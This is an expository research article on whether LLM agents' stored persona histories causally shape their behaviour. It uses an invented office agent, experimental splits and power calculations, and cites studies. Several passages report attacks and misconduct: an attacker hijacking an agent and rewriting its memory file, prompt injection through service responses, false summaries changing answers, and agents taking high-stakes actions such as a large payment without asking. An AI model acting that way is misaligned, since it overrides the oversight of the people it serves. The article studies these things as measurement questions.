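# Whether language-model agents' persona histories causally shape their behaviour

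## What a persona history is and what it might cause

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to hold conversations, operate software and carry out tasks over many steps. Many such agents have a name, a manner and a past. A persona history is stored text that presents past events as the agent's own, such as a backstory from a designer, a diary that the agent keeps, or a log of earlier sessions. Users and developers often explain an agent's conduct by its history, much as they would explain a colleague's. But the model may have produced much the same character from any coherent past, or from a one-line description and no past.

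### Where the past sits

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one session to the next. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, call language models "stateless at inference", meaning that the model itself keeps no record of earlier exchanges. An agent relies on a harness to make up for this. The harness is the software that assembles the model's prompts, stores its memory and runs its tools. Perrier and Bennett describe an agent as a model plus a prompt that sets up its role, with the harness adding memory logs and tool outputs to that prompt as each call needs them.

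Developer interfaces work the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents its main interface as stateless by default, so a developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. A beta feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Developers can also write the earlier "assistant" messages in a request themselves instead of using Claude's. This makes experiments on persona histories possible, because an experimenter can give an agent a different past by editing the text.

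OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants, is a convenient example because it keeps the parts of an agent's memory in separate plain-text files. Its documentation page *System prompt* describes how the harness combines them. The system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, and developers train models to give it special weight. The harness copies into it a persona file (SOUL.md, for character, tone and boundaries), a file with the agent's name, a file about the user, and a curated long-term memory (MEMORY.md). Daily notes stay on disk until the model fetches them with a search tool. The conversation log, which contains the current session's messages, follows the system prompt.

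Wren is an invented agent that works as an office assistant at a veterinary practice. Dr Hale, one of the vets, has just asked Wren to send the October invoices. The prompt for Wren's next reply might contain the following.

| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Developers of the harness | You are a personal assistant with access to email, files and a calendar. |
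| Persona file | The practice manager | You are Wren, the office assistant. You are careful, friendly and a little dry. |
| User file | The practice manager | Dr Hale likes short messages. |
| Curated memory | Wren | In March I sent the invoices without comparing them with the payments ledger. Forty clients paid twice, and Dr Hale spent a week on refunds. |
| Retrieved record | Logging software | 7 September: invoice run finished, 212 sent. |
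| Conversation log | Dr Hale and the model | This morning's greetings, then the request to send the October invoices. |

Retrieval means selecting some records from the hundreds stored and placing them in the prompt. The best-known method comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated a small town of 25 characters. It gives each record three scores. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for each simulated hour since the record was last retrieved. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives the record when the harness stores it. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the present situation, using the cosine similarity between their embedding vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The harness rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds the three, and puts as many top-ranked records into the prompt as will fit.

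Suppose Wren's store held only two records, the September invoice run and an appointment that Wren moved yesterday. The invoice record, now thirty days old, has a raw recency of about 0.03, against 0.89 for the appointment. If the invoice record also has the higher importance rating and matches Dr Hale's request more closely, it scores 2 in total against 1, and the appointment stays on disk. A record that stays on disk cannot affect the reply, except through a summary that already drew on it. OpenClaw's harness applies a cruder limit, by default cutting any injected file to 12,000 characters, so only part of a longer memory file reaches the model.

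### Who writes it

*Generative Agents* gave each character a designed past in a one-paragraph description, and the harness stored each phrase between semicolons as a separate memory. John Lin, a pharmacy shopkeeper, therefore started the simulation with a memory of having known the couple next door for some years, though none of this had happened in the simulation. The same paragraph states that he loves to help people, which is a trait rather than an event. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a teaching text, describes the arrangement in which every prompt includes a short file with the character's name, age, traits and lifestyle, while memories are added only through retrieval. This makes it harder to attribute behaviour to the memories, because the trait description is always present when they are.

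Logging software produces a different sort of history. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, presents soul.py, a small harness with a designed persona file and a memory file. The software appends a record to the memory file after each exchange. The first version put both files into the prompt in full, and a later version retrieves selected entries. Such a log is a fair record of what passed between user and agent, but it does not indicate which parts mattered.

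Agents also write their own persona histories. In *Generative Agents*, the harness added up the importance ratings of recent events. When the sum passed 150, it showed the model the agent's 100 latest records and prompted it for three questions that could be answered from them. It then retrieved material on each question, asked the model for conclusions that cited the supporting records, and stored those conclusions as memories. One was that Klaus Mueller, an agent who had been reading and taking notes, "is dedicated to his research on gentrification". The model had turned records of what he did into a statement about his character, and its own tendencies influenced that step. When people later use a self-written history to explain an agent's persona, they are therefore using something that the persona partly produced.

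*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest public record of agents writing their own memory. In the study, OpenClaw agents ran on a private chat server while twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. The agents could edit every file in their workspaces, including their own operating instructions, and the harness prompted them to save what was worth keeping before it compressed a long session. *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a dashboard from Bau Lab, the university group behind the study, tracks three of the agents, Ash, Doug and Mira, over 22 days in February 2026. It records 335 sessions and 707 edits to text files, 71 of them writes to MEMORY.md. The dashboard describes these memory files as having "defined who they were", but its counts show only that the agents wrote them. A file written by an agent may also hold someone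 else's account. On 11 February an attacker took over Ash's identity, and two complete rewrites of the memory file followed ten minutes apart in the same session. After the second, the agent's name was still "Amber".

### Persona, profile and inducibility

The persona is the character a model speaks and acts as: its name, traits, values and manner. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines it as a consistent set of tendencies across responses, and distinguishes it from the system prompt that elicits it. A model can have a persona prompt in its context and still act as a different character. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) makes the same distinction between a represented and an enacted identity, after studying an agent whose harness had stopped sending the persona prompt on resumed turns.

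A profile is a short summary of a persona (age, occupation, traits) that leaves out particular events, so many different lives can fit the same profile. In *The Situated Identity Test*, He and Yu (2026) imagine two agents called Mara, both 30-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same education, hobbies and temperament. One spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia. The other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. If an agent that has only the profile is asked about tea shops in Kyoto, it can easily invent one, but it cannot tell which Mara it is supposed to be.

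Persona inducibility is how easily a given persona can arise in a model from material other than the history under test. A friend could talk like a pirate without reading a pirate's biography, but would need stories about your grandmother to talk like her. Some personas are similarly easy to induce in language models. *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents* (2025) sets up a sociable agent with the line "Imagine you are an extraverted person" and a few adjectives such as outgoing and energetic. If a line like that is enough to make an agent sociable, then a twenty-page diary full of parties explains little about why an agent given that diary is sociable.

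### Three claims about Wren

People who talk about the effect of an agent's history may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

*Wren can report its history.* When Dr Hale asks what went wrong in March, Wren mentions forty clients and a week of refunds. For this, the history must be in the prompt and the model must be able to read it. This is the skill that He and Yu call memory competence, or consulting the notebook. A model with no persona could answer just as well from the same file.

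*Having a history changes Wren's behaviour.* Suppose Wren sends the October invoices straight away when its memory is empty, but first compares them with the ledger when its memory is restored. The history has then made a difference, but perhaps any page of office memories would have had the same effect, by casting the model as an experienced employee who takes care over routine jobs.

*This history, rather than another coherent one, changes Wren's behaviour in the way its events would predict.* Suppose a second Wren had the same profile and a memory of the same length, but its March disaster was an overwritten calendar and a week of lost appointments. If the events matter, the Wren with the invoice memory should take special care over invoices, and the one with the calendar memory over the calendar. If both check everything equally, the word "careful" in the persona file or the model's ordinary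 caution would be enough to explain it. The claim requires the change to match the events because, as Perrier and Bennett note, small variations in a prompt can make a model's outputs inconsistent. Two different histories will therefore often produce different replies, and a difference alone doesn't show that the events caused it.

People usually mean this last claim when they say that an agent's past made it what it is, and it is the one in dispute. It is also easy to mistake evidence for something else as evidence for this claim. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction to the group's agents, describes an agent that is generic when newly deployed and a week later has an email account, opinions about AI identity and a feud with a sibling agent. The email account certainly came from that week, but the opinions might have appeared after any week on the same model, and nobody can tell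 from one agent with one past. Menon defines identity continuity as closeness between an agent's response distributions at two times, where a response distribution gives the probability of each reply to each input. Forgetting an appointment shifts that distribution, and so does a change of temperament, so the measure does not separate recall from character.

He and Yu do distinguish memory competence, persona consistency (behaving in line with the profile) and situated identity fidelity, which requires an answer to be valid for one particular recorded life at one point in it. Situated identity fidelity is a standard of correctness, so it suits questions with a right answer in the record, such as whether Mara has been to Kyoto. But a causal claim also has to cover conduct for which the record determines no right answer, such as how long Wren hesitates before sending invoices.

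The difference matters in practice to researchers who use models as stand-ins for human respondents. Their method is persona induction, which *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) defines as conditioning a model on information about a particular individual, for instance by opening the prompt with interview questions about age, followed by the person's answers. A researcher might supply a whole life story, but if the model then gives the same answers it would have given from age and occupation alone, the study has simulated a demographic category rather than the particular person.

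Whether a persona history shapes an agent's behaviour matters to owners of long-lived assistants whenever they prune a memory file, move it to a newer model, or restore it after a fault. OpenClaw also lets a developer's add-on code swap the persona file for another while the memory file stays in place. Whether the old agent's habits would survive that swap depends on which of the two files was producing them. The same question matters to someone who tampers with a single memory entry.

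The question also matters to people who have to account for something an agent did. Suppose the October invoices go out three days late and the practice manager asks Wren why. Wren will very likely mention what its history says about March, because that is in the prompt and makes a good reason. That answer shows that Wren can report its history, but it can't settle whether the invoices would have been just as late if the history for March had been different.

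## Stating the causal claim as a comparison between histories

To find out whether the October invoices would have been just as late if March had gone differently, an experimenter can start Wren many times with its real memory in the prompt and the same number of times with something else in its place. She then counts how often the behaviour she is studying occurs in each set of runs. The causal effect of the history on that behaviour is the difference between the two frequencies, provided that only the history has changed.

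Let p(h) be the probability that Wren checks the invoices against the payments ledger when its prompt contains history h, with the model, persona file, tools, settings and request held fixed. The effect of h compared with h′ is p(h) − p(h′). The definition uses probabilities because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a check on one run and no check on the next. "The effect of Wren's history" is undefined until the alternative is specified, which could be an empty file, a page of unrelated notes or a different past.

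Because an agent's past is editable text, the experimenter can also remove it. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) simulates agents that either cooperate with their neighbours or defect. If the length of an agent's record of past dealings is set to zero, the agent can respond only to the present situation.

An edit to the history can still change more than the experimenter intends. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) used models to simulate customers' demand and compared the results with a real experiment on 40 products. Varying the treatment in the prompt also changed things that the prompt left unspecified, and some of the results were implausible. In Wren's case, a memory of forty double payments might lead the model to respond as if the practice keeps poor books, or as if Dr Hale is still annoyed. The text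 would have caused the measured difference, but it would be risky to attribute that difference to the event the text describes. Gui and Toubia improved the results of every model they tested by telling it how the experiment worked. This remedy fits persona histories badly, because an agent told that its memories are being tested is no longer doing an ordinary invoice run.

### Why the agent's own record cannot settle it

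Reading logs takes much less work than running experiments, but logs can seem to show that an agent's notes influence its behaviour when they don't. Wren's memory file expresses a lot of regret about March, and Wren is careful in October. However, Wren wrote that file, and a model with a tendency towards caution would both write anxious notes about its mistakes and check invoices, even if the notes had no influence on the checking.

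Economists have long had the same difficulty with employment records. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, either because unemployment changed them or because they were always more prone to it. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first case true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence, and illustrates them with urns of red and black balls. In the spurious case, each person has an urn with its own fixed mixture, and repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. Somebody who has drawn many reds probably has an urn with more reds, so past draws predict future ones without affecting them. In the true case, everyone starts with the same mixture, and each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn. Past draws again predict future ones, but now partly because they changed what is in the urn.

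The spurious pattern can be large. In an invented population of office agents, half check invoices 80% of the time and half 20% of the time, whatever their memory contains. Each agent does one invoice run, logs whether it checked, and then does another. Among agents whose log records a check, 68% will check again, compared with 32% of the others. This 36-point gap appears even though the logs have no effect on the agents' behaviour.

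Heckman's solution was to follow individuals over time and allow each their own baseline. In his data on married women's employment, estimates that didn't properly account for differences between individuals greatly overstated the effect of past work, though a real effect remained for women past their childbearing years. So finding this confound in an agent's record doesn't prove that the history has no effect. Unlike economists studying workers' careers, experimenters can test this directly by giving one agent's record to a copy of another.

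Reading the transcript more closely won't help either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to the common practice of having a person or a model read a finished run and name the cause of its failure, because a reader cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. In an example from their own work, they used a public collection of attacks on agents to ask which channel delivered the malicious text that led to unsafe actions. Responses from online services accounted for 84.9% of 9,199 unsafe outcomes, but that share could reflect the design of the tasks rather than how agents behave, because 84.6% of the tasks they could classify had placed the attack in a service response. After they adjusted for the type of attack and the behaviour at risk, the odds ratio between service responses and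 local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with a difference in either direction or none. Counting the memories that an agent mentions has the same weakness. If most of Wren's stored memories are about mistakes, most of the memories it cites before a careful act will be about mistakes too.

Experiments that would avoid the problem seem to be rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used two coders to review 41 papers on why agents fail. One coder found one paper that restored a running agent in the middle of a task and continued it from there, and the other found three. Both coders were language models working from summaries, so these counts are only a rough guide.

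### Splitting the total effect into three parts

The simplest experiment compares Wren with its own history to Wren with none. The resulting difference mixes several possible causes, including the mere presence of extra text, the impression of an experienced assistant, and the particular events. Two more histories separate them. One is neutral text of the same length. The other is a fabricated history, which records events that Wren never went through but matches its real one in profile, length and style. The total then splits as follows:

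own − none = (neutral − none) + (fabricated − neutral) + (own − fabricated)

Each name stands for the frequency of the behaviour under that history. The last bracket is the history-specific effect.

Suppose the behaviour is checking the ledger before sending invoices, and the experimenter runs Wren 100 times with each history. The numbers in this table are invented.

| History in Wren's prompt | Content | Runs with a check, out of 100 |
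|---|---|---|
| None | An empty memory file | 30 |
| Neutral | Notes on the printer, the car park and the opening hours | 36 |
| Fabricated, same profile | In March, Wren overwrote the calendar and the practice lost a week of appointments | 58 |
| Own | In March, Wren sent the invoices without a check and forty clients paid twice | 62 |

The total effect is 32 points, which splits into 6 + 22 + 4. Someone who ran only the first and last rows could correctly report that Wren's history more than doubles its rate of checking. But 6 of the 32 points also appear with notes about a printer, and another 22 appear when the past is about a calendar. At most 4 points depend on the events that Wren's users would cite to explain why it is so careful with invoices.

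The three parts always add up to the total by arithmetic, because each intermediate history is added once and subtracted once. The size of each part depends on which control texts the experimenter wrote. If the notes about the car park had described a careful employee, some points would have moved from the second part to the first. A single fabricated history is also a weak control, because its events may happen to encourage or discourage checking, so averaging over several is better. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose an experiment that would measure separate effects of length, of errors in the history and of the history's stated source. They do not add the three effects together, because each comparison uses its own set of texts.

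Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, estimates the first two parts, though his memories describe the user and not the agent. He asked six models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, gave every model the same ten search results for each question, and recorded which sources they cited. Some runs had no memory, and others had a single sentence saying either that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk or that the user likes to read a named publisher. For left-leaning publishers, the houseplant memory changed the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three sources by −2.7 percentage points (95% interval −7.3 to 2.0), so merely having a memory had no detectable effect on average. The stated preference raised that chance by 35.7 points compared with the houseplant memory, and by 33.0 points compared with no memory.

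Results for individual models were less consistent. With the houseplant memory, Claude Fable 5.1 placed the right-leaning publisher among its first three sources 20 percentage points more often, and Claude Opus 5.5 shifted towards right-leaning sources. Neither result is strong evidence, because with six models and five outcomes, chance alone would produce one or two such results. Still, finding that a neutral memory is harmless on one model does not prove that it is harmless on another.

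Removing a history also shortens the prompt, so experiments need a separate control for length. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 264 conversations, the average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, the score rose by 0.068. The benefit therefore came from removing the content of the replies, and shortening the prompt explained little or none of it. These were ordinary task conversations without a persona, and the study compared the model's own replies only with neutral text, so it cannot separate the second and third parts of the split.

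Li and colleagues also found that an average can hide effects in opposite directions. Across all their pass-or-fail tasks, removing the model's earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. A persona history could likewise have an average effect near zero if a bad memory makes Wren check some invoices more and put others off. The history-specific effect is therefore worth reporting for each kind of task as well as overall.

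The run with the agent's own history also needs a check, because cutting text out of the agent's store and inserting other text, as the experimenter does to build the fabricated arm, may itself disturb the agent. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a study of robots, experimenters replaced a robot's history with one from an episode that had the opposite target, and the robot's behaviour followed the substitute. When they put each robot's own history back by the same method, the robots succeeded in 48 of 48 trials with one control system and 47 of 48 with another, so the replacement procedure probably did not cause the change. For Wren, the equivalent is to delete the real memory file and write the same text back before the "own" runs.

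### How many runs a small difference needs

In the invented experiment, a hundred runs per history are enough to support some comparisons, but not a claim about a 4-point difference. If two histories produce checks in 62 and 58 of 100 runs, the standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 6.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, on either side of the difference, so it includes zero.

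| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own − none | 32 | 19 to 45 |
| Neutral − none | 6 | −7 to 19 |
| Fabricated − neutral | 22 | 9 to 35 |
| Own − fabricated | 4 | −10 to 18 |

The experimenter can conclude that a coherent past with this profile makes Wren more careful than neutral notes do. She can't conclude whether the invoice disaster matters, because the data fit both no effect and a true effect of 15 points. She also shouldn't report that Wren's particular events account for an eighth of the total, because both differences are uncertain and the interval for their ratio runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.5.

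To plan a larger experiment, she chooses the smallest difference she wants to detect and the chance of detecting it, which statisticians call power. With 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, the number of runs per history is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.04²

which comes to about 2,350. Halving the difference would quadruple the number. This is the main reason to distrust small studies that compare an agent's own history with a fabricated one and report that it makes no difference.

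The formula assumes independent runs. Sending Wren the same October request 2,350 times would measure precisely how it responds to that request, but not how it handles a refund or a late payment. Spreading the runs over many tasks gives a broader answer, but runs on the same task tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp allow for this in the plan for their experiment, which nobody has yet run. It uses 288 starting points from 144 tasks, with three runs of each per history. They treat this as equivalent to 400 to 550 independent pairs, enough to detect differences of 8 to 10 points. To show that two histories differ by less than 5 points, they would need about 1,500 pairs, or fewer if a pilot study found that paired runs were correlated strongly enough. In an earlier version of the plan, they said the experiment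 would detect differences of 4 or 5 points, but they withdrew that figure because it did not follow from their formula.

Comparing two histories may take fewer samples if both use the same random numbers, because luck then affects both arms alike and partly cancels. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that sharing the source of randomness can reduce the number of samples needed to compare different models. The method should carry over to comparing histories on one model, though that study did not test this. It requires control over sampling, which outside services rarely give. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed, the number that starts a random sequence, to a model hosted by another company. None of four comparable pairs of calls matched, whereas all 34 calls matched on a server they controlled.

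Repeated runs are needed even when the randomness is switched off. Li and colleagues set their models to a temperature of 0, at which a model should always choose its most probable next word. Of their edits to single replies, they then took 60 that had produced large effects and ran each twice more. Only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

### Why a true history cannot act differently from an identical false one

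The truth of a history, as such, cannot change an agent's behaviour, so the history-specific effect cannot be the effect of having really lived through something. Suppose one copy of Wren sent out the invoices twice in March. The other copy did not, but an experimenter has given it an identical memory file, with the same label and the same position in the prompt. The model computes the probabilities of its next words from its weights and its prompt. Both are the same for the two copies, so the copies have exactly the same chance of checking the ledger.

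The argument applies only when the same model reads identical text. A real event usually leaves other traces, such as refunds in the ledger and emails from Dr Hale, and once Wren opens one of them, the two copies are reading different text. If a developer trains the model further on its session logs, the weights also differ. True histories may often be messier or more detailed than invented ones, and a model can respond to those differences. The label on a memory is also text, so changing "you wrote this" to "a colleague wrote this" can alter behaviour even if the event stays the same.

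A fabricated history is no worse a stimulus for experiments than a real one. It reaches the model in the same form, and being false doesn't stop it from working. Comparing an agent's own history with a fabricated one means comparing two contents, one of which comes from the agent's past.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a proposition that resembles this argument but has a different conclusion. Suppose two worlds generate exactly the same kind of archive about a person, but the best action for that person differs, such as joining a religious community in one and staying out in the other. A procedure that uses only the archive must give each answer with the same probability in both worlds. If it picks "join" with probability q, it can pick "stay out" with probability at most 1 − q, so in one of the worlds it will be wrong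 at least half the time. More material of the same kind does not help. The proposition therefore limits what anyone can infer about a person from an archive, but it does not address how a true or false archive affects the model that reads it.

Two other results in the paper come closer. To show that a valid digital signature does not make a statement true, Alpay and Alpay imagine two worlds with the same signed bytes, where the statement is true in one and false in the other. A program that checks signatures receives the same input in both worlds, so its distribution of outputs is the same. The argument about the two Wrens replaces that program with a language model. Their noninterference theorem generalises this to any system whose output depends only on the material selected from an archive. If two archives yield the same selected material, the system will behave identically on both. They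 add that ordinary systems can break this condition, such as when text that never reaches the prompt influences which other records the harness retrieves, or when the model has already trained on that text. An experimenter who runs Wren over many sessions has to match those channels as well.

A small experiment by Alpay and Alpay illustrates this directly. They gave a model with about half a billion parameters 32 invented cases, each with a yes-or-no question about matters such as who had authorised what, and asked each question twice with the answer options in a different order. They then added up to five copies of a summary that contradicted the original record. When a filter removed the summaries before they reached the prompt, the model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly regardless of the number of copies. This result was inevitable because the prompts were identical, and Alpay and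 Alpay do not present it as evidence that the model resists false summaries. Without the filter, five copies changed 21 of the 64 answers, even though each record carried a source label.

In the same experiment, swapping the order of the two options changed the model's yes-or-no answer in 19 of the 32 cases with labelled records, even without false summaries. Larger models may well be less sensitive to such changes, but if a fabricated history differs from the real one in layout, the layout alone could change the model's behaviour. Comparisons between histories should therefore control for layout.

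### Changing the history of an agent in the middle of a task

An experimenter may also want to explain something an agent did halfway through a job, when it had already opened files and sent messages. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such an explanation should rest on an experiment that freezes the agent at that point, changes only the history it sees, and lets it continue. They name four ways to change the history:

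- A healed history repairs an error in the record, or substitutes an ideal record for it. Wren's March entry would now state that it checked the ledger and that all went well.
- A provenance swap keeps every character of a record and attributes it to a different source. The March entry would appear as a note from the previous assistant.
- A length-matched placebo replaces the history with inert or idealised text of the same length and number of turns.
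- An injected event inserts something that did not happen, such as a double billing in the memory of an agent that never had one.

The placebo category is too broad for the three-part split, which must separate inert text from idealised text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues on agents that play a repeated social dilemma. Replacing most of an 80-round record with synthetic cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. The synthetic rounds give the agent a cooperative past, so the record is closer to a fabricated history than to a neutral one. Using inert text, such as a passage about printers and parking, would have tested something different. Healing and injection change a single event and leave the rest of the past in place, so they are the better tools for finding out which memory matters once a history-specific effect exists.

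Freezing the agent also determines which effect the experiment measures. Wren's mistake in March added an entry to its memory and forty refunds to the ledger. If the experimenter removes the mistake from the memory but leaves the ledger alone, she measures the direct effect of what Wren reads about its past while the world stays as it is. The total effect of the mistake is the difference between the actual October and one in which the mistake never happened, where both the memory and the ledger are different. Let p(h, s) be the probability of a check with history h and state of the world s, and let h′ and s′ be the history and state without the mistake. The direct effect is then p(h, s) − p(h′, s), and the total effect is p(h, s) − p(h′, s′).

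The two can differ greatly, because much of what an agent did has lasting effects on the world. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs one after another. Agents that started each bug from a correct copy of the code solved 58.9% of them, while agents that inherited their own earlier work solved 36.5%. The loss came through the code, so rewriting the agents' memories would not have reversed it. To measure a total effect, the experimenter has to start before the event or change both the history and the world.

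Measuring a direct effect can require a combination that would never arise naturally, such as a healed memory beside a ledger full of refunds. Wren might notice the contradiction and become more careful. Li and colleagues have a similar problem, because they kept the users' messages as recorded while replacing the model's replies, and a real user who received different replies might have written something else. An owner who wants to know what will happen if she edits or restores a memory file needs the direct effect, contradictions included, but supporting the claim that March made Wren what it is requires the total effect.

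All of this assumes that the experimenter can restore a saved agent to exactly the state it was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested that assumption on 24 mid-task states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They saved each state, restored it in a new process with the same random seed, and compared the continuation with the uninterrupted run. Although the saved copies were identical byte for byte, the continuation diverged in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies did not record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers, so the restored runs had different tool failures. When the researchers also saved and restored that position, all 24 continuations matched.

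Comparing restored copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault, because five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases while differing from the live run. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because they were the same in every run.

In this measurement, a fixed script rather than a language model supplied every action and retried each failed call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not measured whether such differences would alter what a model does. Their result is therefore evidence about the software around an agent, and it doesn't undermine any particular finding about persona histories. A comparison between two histories remains valid if both continue from the same restored copy, even when that copy has drifted from the original run. In that case, however, the comparison no longer describes what Wren would have done that morning. If the question is how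 often Wren does something, such as check the ledger, restored and live runs need only agree on average. The experimenter can measure that agreement by restoring Wren with its history unedited and comparing those runs with live ones.

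## Choosing a behaviour to measure

An experimenter who can restart Wren with any history still has to choose which behaviour to measure. She could ask Wren what happened in March, ask it to describe itself, or give it a personality questionnaire. She could also give it the October invoices without mentioning March and see whether it opens the ledger. An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Correct answers about the history show that the model read it, but only a change in an unprompted choice shows that the history influenced what the agent did.

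### Questions about the past

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, measured both how well a model answers questions about the past and how often it uses the past when nobody asks. Their benchmark consists of synthetic conversations between users and fictional characters, which they built from patterns in a month of real chats. It has 511 direct questions about earlier events and 310 probes in which the user, in natural dialogue, says something that makes an old memory relevant without mentioning it. The reply passes if it contains a detail or an action that the character could not have inferred from the user's message alone. General sympathy doesn't count, but keeping a distance that the user once asked for does, even if the character never mentions the request.

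In one condition, Jia and colleagues skipped the memory search and put the right memories straight into the prompt. The model then answered 96.67% of the direct questions correctly but passed only 50.65% of the probes. On the 176 probes that cover the same memories as the direct questions, the gap was 41.0 percentage points. The results varied with the kind of memory.

| What the reply should draw on | Probes | Passed with no memory | Passed with the right memories |
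|---|---|---|---|
| A past fact or event | 143 | 7.7% | 53.8% |
| A rule of the fictional world | 33 | 3.0% | 63.6% |
| The relationship with the user | 47 | 6.4% | 42.6% |
| The character's own principles and habits | 52 | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| The user's preferences | 35 | 11.4% | 20.0% |

The memories made a large difference on the probes of principles and habits, which are the closest to a persona history. They made almost no difference on the probes of user preferences, where the scores of 20.0% and 11.4% represent 7 and 4 probes out of 35. The model without memories also lacked the last ten turns of conversation, so part of each difference may come from those turns.

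Differences between the prompts probably explain part of the gap between answering direct questions about a memory and using it in a reply. For direct questions, the model had instructions not to role-play and to draw on the recalled information as much as possible, while for the probes it had instructions to play the character and reply naturally. Also, a reply that failed a probe did not use the memory in the way the benchmark required, but the memory may still have changed the reply in some other way. The 50.65% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the memories had any influence.

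An experimenter who chooses between set-ups by quizzing the character about its past can pick the one in which that past has less visible effect. Jia and colleagues built MindMem, a system in which a small trained model selects memories and writes a short suggestion about how the reply might use them. With MindMem, the character answered 82.58% of the direct questions, fewer than when it was given the right memories, but it passed more of the probes (59.03%).

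### Self-descriptions and questionnaires

An open request such as "tell me about yourself" shows which parts of a model's stored identity it mentions without being asked about them. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) compared such requests with direct questions. They wrote 16 synthetic identities, each with a name, a parent identity, a mission, a ranking of values and a set way of addressing a human collaborator. The harness loaded the identity from a private file at the start of every conversation, so the test messages did not have to repeat it. The answer key stayed outside the agent's process. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) each answered 32 probes for every identity, for a total of 1,536 responses.

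The models named the parent correctly in all 48 combinations of identity and model when asked directly. Zhao and Zhao also asked for a four-sentence introduction covering who the agent was, where it came from, what it was there to do and how it addressed its collaborator. Only 1 of the 48 introductions named the parent and 14 gave the agent's own name, while 42 included the form of address.

The wording of the request explained much of this. In a follow-up with Luna and eight of the identities, Zhao and Zhao replaced phrases such as "where you come from" with the names of the fields, such as "your direct identity parent". Seven of the eight introductions then contained the agent's name, its parent and the form of address, up from none. In another follow-up, they kept the original request but changed the label of the agent's software in the startup text. The agent's name then appeared in seven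 of eight introductions instead of one, but the parent appeared in none. If Wren leaves the March invoices out of its self-description, it may have understood the question differently from how it was meant.

Personality questionnaires have a different weakness. A typical item asks how well a sentence such as "I check my work carefully" describes the respondent, on a scale from 1 to 5. Wren's persona file already describes it as careful, so it can answer 5 without any history. A second Wren that overwrote the calendar instead of double-billing clients can also answer 5, in which case the questionnaire would miss the difference between invoices and calendars that the experimenter is looking for. If the ratings do differ between two histories, the history has changed how Wren describes itself. This is a real effect, but the experimenter would still need to watch Wren work to find out whether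 it checks anything. Probes of a model's internal representations leave the same question open, because a model can represent a trait without acting on it.

### Choices in tasks that do not mention the past

Zhao and Zhao also tested whether the models acted on the stored identity. The identities came in pairs with different values, so the right choice for one was wrong for the other. A typical probe described four lawful and equally feasible plans and asked for a decision. The model scored only if it chose correctly for both members of a pair. Always choosing the same plan therefore scored nothing, and guessing among four plans had a 1 in 16 chance of success. Seven probes used this design, giving 28 comparisons in the first set of eight identities. Sol got 26 right, Luna 22 and Terra 10.

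These choices went beyond recall because the models had to apply stored values to new cases. But the prompt included an instruction to choose by the model's "highest differentiating stable priority", which directed the model back to the identity file. For Wren, the equivalent would be adding "remember your priorities" to the request for the October invoices. The order of values is also part of the agent's profile and doesn't record any past event.

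*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) removed such cues. In each experiment, an agent went through a harmless scripted session and wrote a note about it. The researchers then started a new session with the note loaded and gave the agent a task that never mentioned the earlier session. They compared its choices with those of the same model without a memory. The study covered five Claude models and GPT-5.6.

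For one set of notes, agents did routine chores such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The later tasks had much higher stakes, such as applying a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Each contained a reason to check with the user, which the agent would find if it looked. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent acted without asking, on 100 tasks from everyday life. A transcript is the full text of the earlier session, loaded in place of the note.

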